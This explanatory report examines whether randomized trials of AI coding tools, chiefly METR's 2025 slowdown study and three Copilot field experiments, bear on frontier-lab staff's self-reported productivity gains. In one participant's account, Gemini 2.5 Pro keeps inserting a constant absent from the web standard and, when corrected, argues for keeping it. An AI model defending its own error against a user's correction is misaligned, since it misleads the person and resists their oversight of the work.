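# Whether randomized trials of AI coding assistance transfer to frontier-lab research work

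## What the trials measured, and what lab research work is

AI coding assistants use large language models to write and correct code. The early ones were autocomplete tools, which suggest the next lines as a developer types. During 2025 many developers moved on to coding agents, which plan, write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. Researchers have measured how such tools affect programmers' work in randomized trials, where chance decides which people or tasks get the AI tool, so that other differences average out. The results differ. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers took 19% longer with AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) found that developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer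 finished about a quarter more tasks with it.

Researchers and engineers at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, report much larger gains. The best-known figures come from Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI models. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company expects this count overstates the real gain. Some people take such reports as evidence that transformative AI, meaning AI that would remake the economy and society, is near. They reason that a lab whose staff work several times faster will build its next model sooner, that the next model will speed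 the staff up further, and that the process could end with AI systems designing their own successors. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%.

That argument starts from self-reported speedup, a person's own estimate of how much faster AI makes them, and such estimates can be badly wrong. METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 that relied on a staff survey. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Randomized trials replace the estimate with a measured comparison, but the people in them were not lab researchers, and they worked on other tasks, mostly with older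 tools. The trials are therefore a useful check on lab staff's estimates only if their results transfer, meaning that they also hold for different people, tasks and tools.

### What randomization secures

Developers who choose to use AI differ from those who avoid it. They may be younger or keener, or their work may suit the tool better. Comparing the two groups mixes the effect of the tool with the effects of these differences. This is one form of selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Random assignment makes who gets the tool independent of these differences.

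Random assignment does not make a trial's participants representative of a wider population. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review for physicians, explains that estimating an effect in a whole population would require random sampling, which is virtually impossible in a clinical trial because it enrolls whoever arrives at the clinic and meets the entry criteria. The coding trials did not randomly sample programmers either, let alone lab researchers. Becker and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and by writing to active contributors on GitHub. Cui and colleagues analyzed rollouts that companies ran on their own staff for business reasons.

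The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, as summarized in *Randomised trials in context*, argues that a successful trial gives good evidence that a treatment helped some of the people in it, but that showing it will help people in another population takes separate evidence. *When randomization is not enough* applies this idea to beta-blockers, a class of heart drug whose trials have produced differing results. According to the paper, the drug acts on the body in the same way everywhere, but whether patients do better depends on the conditions around them.

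Without reasons to think the settings are alike in the ways that matter, the 19% slowdown does not refute an insider who reports a fourfold gain from AI tools, and the gain at the three companies does not support that report. Becker and colleagues make the same point about their own result and warn against reading it as proof that AI tools are useless elsewhere.

Trials also differ in what they randomize. Becker and colleagues randomized tasks. Each of 16 developers listed real pieces of work on their own project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI, and the tasks were then randomly assigned to allow AI or not. Each developer thus serves as their own comparison, and nobody can redefine the work after seeing what the tool is good at. Cui and colleagues used data in which access to the tool was randomized by person or by team. A developer who has the tool for months can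 rearrange the working week around it, which is closer to what happens when a lab adopts one, but the results are noisier. Before the experiment, the Microsoft developers who later got the tool averaged 0.87 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.50. (A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review, which many studies count as one unit of finished work.) With that much variation between developer-weeks, even thousands of participants give an imprecise estimate.

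Task-level randomization has its own weakness, which grew as the tools improved. In METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR (2026) notes that randomizing developers instead of tasks would reduce this problem but worsen recruitment, because fewer developers would join a study that might bar them from AI altogether.

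### The results on one scale

The studies report their results in ways that invite misreading. A speedup factor makes them easier to compare: it is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so that anything above 1 is faster and anything below 1 is slower. Becker and colleagues report a percentage change in time,

$$S = \frac{\text{expected time with AI allowed}}{\text{expected time with AI disallowed}} - 1,$$

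and the speedup factor is then $1/(1+S)$. Tasks that take 19% longer give 1/1.19 = 0.84. The developers from that trial who returned for METR's second one took an estimated 18% less time with AI, which gives 1/0.82 = 1.22.

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, show why the conversion matters. They hired 95 freelancers to write a small web server in JavaScript, gave about half of them the autocomplete tool GitHub Copilot, and reported that this group finished "55.8% faster". The average times were 71.17 minutes with Copilot and 160.89 without, which is a 55.8% reduction in time and a speedup factor of 2.26, though a reader could take "55.8% faster" to mean a factor of 1.56. Output counts convert more simply, since 26% more tasks in the same period is a factor of 1.26.

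| Study | Result as reported | Speedup factor | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 19% more time per task | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| METR, second trial, returning developers | 18% less time per task | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| METR, second trial, new recruits | 4% less time per task | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |
| Cui and colleagues | 26% more pull requests per week | 1.26 | about 1.06 to 1.46 |
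| Peng and colleagues | 55.8% less time on one set task | 2.26 | 1.27 to 9.1 |

Cui and colleagues report a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, and the range given here for their estimate extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The ranges are wide. METR also considers its second trial unreliable and thinks it probably understates the gain, because the developers who expected the most from AI tended not to take part.

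The company result fits only loosely in this table, because tasks finished per week and time per task are different quantities. A person whose pull requests take a fifth less time will not necessarily finish a quarter more of them. They may spend the saved hours on something else, or they may do many more pull requests and less of other work. This is task substitution, a change in which tasks people choose to do once AI makes some of them faster.

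METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer keeps splitting the day evenly and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. Counting pull requests gives a factor of 2. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a factor of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a factor of 1.5. If the value of a day is the square root of documents times pull requests, it has risen by a factor of 1.41. The gaps widen as the tool improves. If the time for a pull request falls from five hours to one, and the engineer divides the day to get the most value, the factors become 1.67 for the old tasks, 3 for the new ones and 2.24 for value. METR shows that the factor for value lies between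 those for the old and new tasks whenever people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task, which real people may well not do.

"Uplift", meaning how much AI raises what a person or team gets done, covers all of these, and survey answers depend heavily on which one the respondent has in mind. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Anthropic polled staff about the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless, which should exclude most task substitution, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of their new tasks anyway.

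*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) counts 187 different markers of productivity and related outcomes in the research on coding assistants, and a single study typically uses five. The paper also finds that results look better when researchers ask people for their impressions than when they measure. The difference between self-reported and measured speedup is the perception gap. It was large in the trial by Becker and colleagues, where developers had a measured speedup factor of 0.84 but believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, a factor of 1.25.

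### What lab researchers do

Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and pick the next idea. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic labs for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and found that the same person often does both. The interviewees described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and results. They said that forming hypotheses and planning were vital but took far less time than coding and debugging, which remained central even for senior researchers who managed others.

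A week in that loop might begin with choosing a question, such as whether a form of attention (the part of a language model that relates words to one another) that needs less computation would work as well as the usual one. The researcher then writes the experiment code. One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month implementing variants of attention. The job goes to a shared cluster of chips, where it waits in a queue and then runs. Writing the code faster does not shorten the run. The results may be wrong without any error message, a kind of fault that another interviewee described as very hard to track down. The researcher then discusses the results with colleagues, writes them up and decides what to try next.

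Lab staff also do a good deal of upkeep around this loop. The most detailed description of lab work is *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), in which the research institute Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, modeled on the US government's database of occupations. One category includes watching training runs and rescuing those that go wrong, keeping large clusters healthy, and keeping models available to the public. Epoch AI drew the list from published work and brainstorming and presents it as a first attempt. The list covers what people do at a lab but not how many hours each task takes.

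How much of their time researchers spend coding is mostly guesswork. Kwa (2026), of METR, assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis, and its estimates depend heavily on that number. If every project needs code and other work in fixed proportion, even instant coding could at most double a researcher's output. If researchers can partly replace one with the other, a standard economic formula implies that eight times as much code yields $8^{0.5} = 2.83$ times as much research, assuming that AI helps only with code and that the new lines are as good as the old. A lab's overall progress also depends on computing power. Using a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa estimates that a factor of 2.83 for researchers would mean about 1.77 for the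 lab's research and development as a whole. An insider can therefore be right about a large gain in coding even though the lab speeds up much less.

### Four differences that decide transfer

How well the trials predict lab work depends first on how well developers know the code. The open-source developers studied by Becker and colleagues had contributed to their projects for five years on average and knew them so well that an assistant could add little. The freelancers studied by Peng and colleagues started from a template they had just received. Lab staff seem closer to the open-source developers. But by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging, and people may know code less well when they did not write it.

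The type of task differs too. Becker and colleagues asked for tasks of at most two hours, with longer ones broken up, and other developers usually reviewed the results against a project's established standards. Diagnosing a failing training run or a puzzling experimental result can take days, and there is no such standard for reviewing the work. Some lab work is ordinary software engineering, though, and the trials should apply more directly to it.

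The tools also came from different generations. The company experiments tested Copilot as it was in 2022 and 2023, when it was an autocomplete tool. The developers who slowed down in 2025 mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor, which already included an agent. Anthropic's staff were answering about Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that can work for many hours on its own.

Peng and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both found larger gains among less experienced developers. If that pattern holds among the most experienced developers, lab researchers should gain less than the company average. But skill at using AI is separate from programming skill, and lab researchers may have more of it than the trial participants did. Only 44% of the developers in the 2025 slowdown trial had used Cursor before it began, whereas lab researchers work with these models every day and help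 build them.

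## The 2025 slowdown trial and the case for discounting insiders

The slowdown that Becker and colleagues measured surprised both them and the developers who took part. It also gave people inclined to doubt lab staff's estimates a concrete reason to do so. If skilled programmers can believe an AI tool is saving them time when it is slowing them down, a researcher's sense of working several times faster may be weak evidence of a real speedup. How weak it is depends on what happened in the trial and which of its findings carry over to a lab.

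### How the trial worked

METR ran the trial between February and June 2025. Fifty-one developers filled in an interest survey. METR narrowed them down to about 20 with a long record on their projects, and 16 supplied the data. These 16 had made an average of 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes) each to their project. The projects included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

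METR paid the developers $150 an hour. A bonus for each finished task would have encouraged them to work faster, but Becker and colleagues thought it might also lead developers to split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards. Each developer had a half-hour introductory call that included basic training in Cursor. On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they expected it not to help. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI, including autocomplete tools built on language models.

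A simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each. They logged the time they actively spent on each task before and after a colleague reviewed it, excluding the days spent waiting for the reviewer. These logs are self-reports, but recording how long a task took is much easier than estimating a speedup, which requires guessing how long the same task would have taken in other circumstances. The logs also agree with the screen recordings that most developers made. On tasks with a recording, the slowdown is 24% by logged time and 25% by recording length.

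A plain comparison of average times puts the slowdown at 34%. That is probably too high, because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be somewhat harder. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

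Here $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI on the task and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{T}_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for difficulty. Developers made the forecasts before the coin flip, so its outcome could not influence them. The term $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that makes a task quick or slow. The percentage change in time is $e^{\beta} - 1$. The estimate of $\beta$ is about 0.17, which gives the 19% slowdown, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Other versions of the regression gave similar estimates.

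### What people expected, and what they believed afterwards

The trial also collected estimates of AI's effect from the developers and from outside experts. The developers made forecasts for each task, and after the study they answered one survey question about how much AI had changed their speed across all their tasks, entering 2 for twice as fast and 0.5 for half as fast. METR also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result, and offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy.

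| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecast | 39% less | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Developers, forecast | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers, afterwards | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84 |

The machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier labs, knew how the trial worked, which projects it covered and how much experience the developers had with AI, but as a group they still expected a large gain. Their expertise did little to prevent them from overestimating these tools. This doesn't show that lab staff misjudge their own speed, because predicting how much a tool will help strangers is a different task.

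The developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks that allowed AI and 0.59 for the rest, so they were not bad at estimating in general. They also had some idea of where AI would be useful. On the third of tasks where they forecast the biggest savings, AI did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. Their mistake was thinking that AI helped on average.

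After the trial, the developers estimated a speedup factor about 1.5 times the measured one. If the true slowdown were only 2%, at the bottom of the interval, the ratio would still be almost 1.3. Each developer had worked for about 30 hours, with AI allowed on more than half of the tasks, yet their average estimate had moved by only four percentage points. Their later estimates seem to reflect their original expectations more than what happened.

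### Why the work took longer

The developers could choose not to use AI, so in principle having access to it should not have slowed them down. Becker and colleagues considered 21 factors that might explain the slowdown and checked them against surveys, interviews, screen recordings and subsets of the data. They judged that five probably contributed, found evidence against six and could not reach a conclusion on the other ten. The trial was too small to test each factor properly, so these judgments are informed guesses.

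One probable cause of the slowdown is the developers' over-optimism about AI. Developers who think AI is saving them time will keep using it on tasks where it slows them down.

Another factor in the slowdown is the developers' knowledge of their projects, since they lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. Much of this knowledge was unwritten. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of backward compatibility, but the model had no access to that information. The size and complexity of the projects also caused trouble. Developers reported having to find and remove stray changes that the tools made in other parts of the code.

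The remaining probable cause is unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated, and all said they had to modify AI-written code. One spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve a problem before discarding the changes and writing the solution by hand.

Labelers classified what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds, and Becker and colleagues analyzed the 84 hours, covering 74 tasks, that passed their quality checks. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% waiting for it, and additional time writing prompts. They were also idle somewhat more often. The recordings can't explain the whole slowdown, and Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, an essay written with early access to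 the study, notes that they leave out many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns, partly because shorter videos were cheaper to label.

Some of the unsettled factors affect what the slowdown means. Developers may have done more work on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.16), and those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others. Developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Developers who find the work easier have a good reason to like the tool, and could easily mistake less effort for less time.

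The experiment may also have encouraged developers to overuse AI. Newman reports that only 70 of the 246 tasks came from developers who said they had used AI as they normally would. The other developers were experimenting with it or using it as much as possible. The normal users lost less time but still did not save any. The trial also did not test more elaborate ways of using the models, such as generating many solutions and picking the best.

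The trial may also have missed heavy users of AI, who could have declined to join a study that would take it away on half their tasks. Its tasks were on the short side for these developers and left out code review and design discussions. Developers could choose the order of their tasks, so they might have saved those without AI for when they had more energy, although none reported doing this. Extra work after review explains little of the slowdown, since it averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

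There was better evidence that the slowdown was not an artifact of the method. Developers who used similar code editors with and without AI still took 24% longer when AI was allowed. Labelers saw AI use in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks that did not allow it. Developers used AI on most of the tasks that allowed it, and mainly chose models that were among the best at the time. Among developers who finished every task they had committed to, the slowdown was 21%. The slowdown also remained under other ways of measuring time and estimating the effect.

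### One participant's experience

A participant who has maintained jsdom since 2012 later described the work in detail. The project reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript and has about a million lines of code. Over several weekends in March and April 2025, the maintainer worked through 19 tasks, nine of them with AI allowed, and recorded about 31 hours. The maintainer had little experience with coding agents before the trial and mostly used the one built into Cursor.

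One job was to write a large number of tests for known bugs. The surrounding folders were full of examples, but the agent's tests didn't follow simple conventions, such as linking to the bug report, and often covered invented situations instead of the bug a user had reported. The maintainer kept refining the instructions until three or four tests in a row came out right, but the output eventually went wrong again and the maintainer had to restart the session. The job took 4 hours and 20 minutes, against an estimate of one hour.

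Another job, finding out why some tests ran slowly, took 4 hours and 7 minutes instead of the estimated 30 minutes. Neither overrun proves that AI wasted time, because both jobs might have taken longer without it. Estimates for tasks done without AI were also wrong in both directions. One bug fix took 6 minutes instead of 20, and one infrastructure task took 90 minutes instead of 60. Only an average over many tasks can separate the tool's effect from such estimation errors.

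The models were also poor at turning web standards into code. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that is not in the relevant standard, apparently because older parts of the standard have similar ones. When the maintainer objected, it produced arguments for keeping the constant.

The maintainer found some repetitive work more fun with AI. Getting the agent to finish a job with as little help as possible was like a game, and more enjoyable than writing dozens of similar tests by hand, but looking back the maintainer did not think it was faster. On the tasks without AI, the maintainer wrote code with no waiting and kept a screen recorder running to discourage distractions. This is one plausible explanation for the perception gap, though a single account can't show that the other developers went wrong for the same reason. The maintainer now thinks it would be better to give all nine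 tasks to separate agents at once and review their work as it came in, which the trial was not set up to measure.

### The argument against insiders

The argument for giving insiders' reports little weight runs as follows:

1. Skilled developers working on their own projects took longer with AI.
2. The same developers believed afterwards that AI had made them faster.
3. Lab staff who report a speedup are offering the same kind of testimony.
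4. Their reports therefore deserve little weight as evidence of how much faster they work.

Newman suggests, based on the trial, that the enthusiasm in stories from the labs may be partly misplaced. But Newman does not dismiss the stories altogether, because some lab work, such as writing the code for a small training experiment, suits AI better than a huge old codebase does, and engineers at the labs may be better at using their own tools. When METR's staff released the result, they said they had become more pessimistic about proposals to track the acceleration of AI research inside labs through simple employee surveys.

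The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this argument with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a February 2026 interview. Patel described the result as a 20% drop in merged output, although the trial measured time. Amodei replied that the gain within Anthropic was "really unambiguous", and that a company under such commercial pressure would notice if its tools were secretly slowing it down, because it sees the results in its model launches. Patel then asked why the lab with the best coding model had not gained a larger lead over its rivals. Amodei estimated the total speedup from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier, and said the advantage was only starting to matter.

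People are less likely to misremember a launch schedule than their own working speed, so Amodei's reply adds evidence beyond the staff's testimony. But there is no version of Anthropic without AI to compare the company with, and its pace also depends on its computing power and staff size. His figure is also far lower than the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's research staff later estimated for themselves, although a whole company can speed up much less than the people in it.

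Most of the dispute is about the third premise. The testimony is very similar in one respect. Lab staff who answer a poll, like the developers in METR's exit survey, have to sum up weeks of varied work in a single number, with no record of how the same work would have gone without AI. Usage data can show how often people use a tool and what they use it for, but that does little to fill the gap. In August 2025 Anthropic combined a survey of 132 engineers and researchers with 53 interviews and data on their use of its coding agent, and concluded that engineers were getting a lot more done. But the developers in METR's trial used AI on most of the tasks that allowed it, and it still slowed them down.

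Lab staff have had far more practice with these tools than the developers in the trial, which might make them better judges. But they have a reason to think well of the tools, because their employers sell them. Task substitution may also inflate their estimates, whereas the developers judged tasks they had chosen in advance.

Giving little weight to lab staff's reports about AI's effect on their work means relying on whatever other evidence there is. Even ignoring those reports entirely would not justify concluding that AI slows the staff down.

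### The slowdown and the error in judgment

The trial found that AI slowed people down and that they overestimated how much it helped them. Either finding could transfer to a lab without the other.

The slowdown depends heavily on the setting. Apart from over-optimism, all the probable causes involve the developers' knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects, or the limits of early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. METR's follow-up later that year also suggested that returning developers worked faster with AI.

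METR (2025) considered the error in developers' self-estimates more robust than the exact size of the slowdown, and expected it to hold in more settings. It considered building its main chart around the error, but kept the slowdown in the title because it was a real measurement and because playing it down might have reflected METR's own high opinion of AI. One reason it gave the error more weight is that the confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero but stays far from the 20% or 24% time saving that the developers believed in. Another reason to expect the error elsewhere is that people who have just done a task with AI never see how long it would have taken without it, whether they work in a lab or on an open-source project.

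People can therefore be faster with AI and still misjudge how much faster. Suppose a researcher spends five hours on a task that would have taken eight without AI, a speedup factor of 1.6. If the researcher overstates the speedup by the same ratio as the developers in the trial, they will report a factor of about 2.4.

Dividing the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff by the same ratio leaves about 2.7. This is only a rough illustration, because the staff estimated output and the developers estimated time, but it shows that an error of the size METR measured would reduce a very large claimed gain without eliminating it.

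The developers' estimates changed only slightly, which suggests that people mostly report what they expected in advance. If so, the error could be larger at labs, where expectations of AI are high. But a large effect should also be easier to notice. A developer is much more likely to miss the difference between 100 minutes and 119 than the difference between a day and a week. The trial measured one average error around one modest effect, so it can't show whether expectations or the size of the effect matters more. It gives good reason to doubt the exact size of an insider's reported speedup, but much weaker reason to doubt that someone who reports a very large speedup is faster at all.

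### How much one trial can support

Sixteen developers is a small sample. The 246 tasks give a fairly good picture of these developers but a weaker one of others like them. When Becker and colleagues recalculated the interval treating both the developers and the tasks as random samples, it became somewhat wider. The lower end of the original interval was only two points above zero, so the wider one comes close to zero or includes it. The perception gap is less affected by this problem because it is much larger.

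Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI, but Quentin Anthony had an estimated speedup of 38%, the best result in the trial. According to the Engineering Enablement podcast episode *Unpacking METR's findings*, Anthony is head of model training at the AI company Zyphra and contributes to the research group EleutherAI. His regular job is thus close to frontier-lab work, which makes his result suggestive, but the trial's one EleutherAI project supplied only ten tasks, and the best of 16 noisy estimates is probably partly luck.

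Recht (2025) doubts that more statistical checks would settle much, because in quantitative social science one check always leads to another. Recht considers METR's analysis typical of the field, and still concludes that people are far too optimistic about the productivity gains from coding tools. So a critic can doubt the exact size of the slowdown and still accept the finding that developers misjudged AI's effect. Recht also takes the trial to show that expert developers are not great at predicting how long tasks will take. The correlations of about 0.6 suggest that they were much better at this than at predicting the effect of AI.

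A more common objection is that the developers had too little practice. Commenting on the paper by Becker and colleagues, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that AI tools take much longer to learn than people expect and that the developers in the trial were still learning to use them. Nate Rush, one of the paper's authors, replied that some earlier studies had found speedups among developers with no more experience with their tools. Long practice with AI might also make people worse at working without it, which would raise the measured speedup even if their work with AI did not improve. Rush agreed that some skills may take hundreds of hours to acquire and that the trial provides little evidence about them.

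The trial's data offer little support for either side. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made no clear difference. The original analysis showed a speedup of about 25% for the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, which critics emphasized. A second developer later told METR that they had misreported their experience and belonged in the same group. Including that developer's tasks brings the group's estimated speedup down to roughly zero. The objection also concerns the slowdown more than the perception gap, because if the developers were still learning, they also failed to notice how much the learning slowed them down.

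A later reanalysis takes up the problem of setting directly. It treats the trial as one draw from the many trials that someone could have run with other developers, projects and tools:

$$y = \mu + u + e$$

Here $y$ is the measured effect of AI on time (on a logarithmic scale), $\mu$ is the average effect across all settings, $u$ is this setting's difference from that average, and $e$ is the error from sampling a limited number of tasks. One trial gives no information about how much $u$ varies between settings, so the reanalysis uses an estimate from groups of randomized trials in medicine and economics. The trials within each group addressed the same question in different places.

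If effects vary between settings as much as they do in economics, the 95% range for the average effect runs from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, or speedup factors from a little over 2 down to about 0.34. A repeat of the trial in a new setting would also deviate from that average, so its result could range from about 71% less time to 350% more. The probability that AI slows people down on average is between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions. The estimate for METR's own setting hardly changes and still shows a slowdown of between about 2% and 39%.

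These ranges depend more on the variation borrowed from other fields than on the trial. The economics collection contains only 33 studies, and trials of AI tools may vary less than trials of economic policies or drugs. Under a looser assumption, the range for a repeat trial widens to roughly eight times faster or slower. Still, the reanalysis shows that a slowdown in one setting rules out little in another, even if METR measured it perfectly.

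The same caution applies to the perception gap, which the reanalysis did not examine. The gap was measured in a single trial with one group of developers, which is not enough to tell how much such gaps vary. The main reason to expect a similar gap elsewhere is that people in other workplaces also never see how long their work would have taken without AI.

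## Company field experiments and the case for expecting moderate gains

Frontier labs have salaried staff, shared infrastructure and launch dates, so in some ways they resemble Microsoft more than an open-source project. The main randomized evidence from such workplaces comes from the three company rollouts of Copilot that Cui and colleagues analyzed. These were field experiments, meaning randomized trials on people doing their ordinary jobs, and they took place when Copilot was still an autocomplete tool.

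### Three rollouts of Copilot

Microsoft started its experiment in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It randomly selected about half of 1,746 developers to get access to Copilot, assigning 616 of the developers individually and the other 1,130 by team. Those selected were invited by email to sign up, but only 8.5% did in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised take-up to 42.5%. By then developers in the control group were asking for Copilot too, and Microsoft gave it to everyone in April, earlier than planned. For most of the experiment, therefore, few developers in either group were using Copilot.

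Accenture, a consulting and IT services company, ran its experiment from July to December 2023 in offices in Southeast Asia. It randomized 320 developers individually and gave 61% of them access. It also offered training and asked managers to encourage use, and take-up passed 60% within a couple of months.

The third company, an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer, gave Copilot to all 3,054 participating developers in September and October 2023. Only the week in which each of the 432 teams received it was randomized, so the longest gap between teams was about six weeks. Adoption leveled off at a rate similar to that at the other companies, where 30% to 40% of developers never tried the tool.

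| Company | Developers analyzed | Extra pull requests from using Copilot | Standard error (points) | Weight in pooled figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27.4% | 12.9 | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | 17.9% | 18.7 | 30% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,030 | 54.0% | 42.6 | 6% |
| All three | 4,867 | 26.1% | 10.3 | 100% |

Only Microsoft's estimate is clearly above zero on its own. Accenture started an earlier trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after laying off 19,000 employees, including 42% of the participants. Cui and colleagues estimate a 39% drop in pull requests among the 204 who remained, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. They left this trial out of the main estimate because the records of who used Copilot were incomplete. Including it lowers the pooled gain to 21%.

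### From being offered the tool to using it

Access to Copilot was randomized, but developers chose whether to use it, so comparing users with non-users would bring back the selection effect that randomization removes. Cui and colleagues therefore start by comparing everyone who was offered Copilot with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it. During the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers who were offered Copilot finished 3.9% more pull requests than those who were not.

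That average includes many people who ignored the offer. If the offer affects output only by getting people to use Copilot, the whole difference must come from those it persuaded:

$$\text{effect of using} = \frac{\text{effect of the offer}}{\text{difference in the share using}}$$

Microsoft's figures imply that the share using Copilot differed between the groups by about 17.6 percentage points on average over those weeks. Dividing the 3.9% gain from being offered Copilot by 0.176 gives a gain of about 22% from using it. The same division raises the error from 3.8 percentage points to 22.

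To reduce the standard error, Cui and colleagues also use data from after the control group got access, when fewer of its members than of the treatment group had adopted the tool. They weight each week by the difference in take-up between the two groups. This makes sense because a week in which both groups use Copilot equally contains no information about its effect. But the headline estimate depends on the weighting. Without it, the estimate for Microsoft is 10.5% with a standard error of 24.8 points, and the pooled estimate is 18.7% with a standard error of 15.1. Nobody registered an analysis plan before the experiments ended, so the researchers had not committed to this weighting in advance.

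The last step is to combine the companies. Each estimate gets a weight of one divided by its squared standard error, so noisier results count for less. The pooled standard error is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/12.88^2 + 1/18.72^2 + 1/42.63^2}} = 10.3.$$

The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but gets only 6% of the weight, because its comparison was so short.

The error stays large even with almost 5,000 people, partly because weekly output is uneven. Microsoft's developers completed a pull request in only 37% of weeks, and Accenture's in 13%. Low take-up matters even more. The error is inversely proportional to the difference in take-up between the treatment and control groups, but it falls only with the square root of the number of developers, so doubling that difference reduces the error as much as quadrupling the sample.

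The result applies to developers who started using Copilot because of the offer. They may have been the people with the most to gain, or just the ones who read the email offering it. A lab where nearly everyone uses AI has no such group, and its average gain could be higher or lower.

### What pull requests count

Cui and colleagues also counted commits and builds. A build turns code into a program that can run, and it fails if the code has certain kinds of error. Copilot raised commits by about 14%, which could be due to chance, and builds by 38%. More builds may mean more work, or more trial and error by developers who accept a suggestion and compile it to test it. Accenture's results fit the second explanation better, because builds there rose by 92% while the share that succeeded fell by 17%.

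A pull request is closer to finished work, since colleagues normally review it before it becomes part of the product. But what goes into a pull request varies by company. Before the experiments, Microsoft completed about 0.86 per developer each week and Accenture about 0.13, partly because Accenture's developers often change a client's live software and must pass more checks. Comparing percentage changes within each company avoids this problem, but a one-line fix still counts as much as a major redesign.

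Developers could also raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, examined this possibility using 43 weeks of data on 16,223 Microsoft engineers. They compared each engineer's weeks of heavier and lighter Copilot use at equal coding time, and tested whether smaller pull requests or easier tasks could explain the difference. A later Microsoft study by Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, notes that the earlier study's gains remained after this adjustment for effort. The comparison was not randomized, so something else that changed from week to week could still explain the gains.

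Counts of pull requests leave out most of the work of deciding what to build. This matters more at a lab, where a researcher may spend a productive week writing code to test an idea, find that the idea is wrong and merge nothing.

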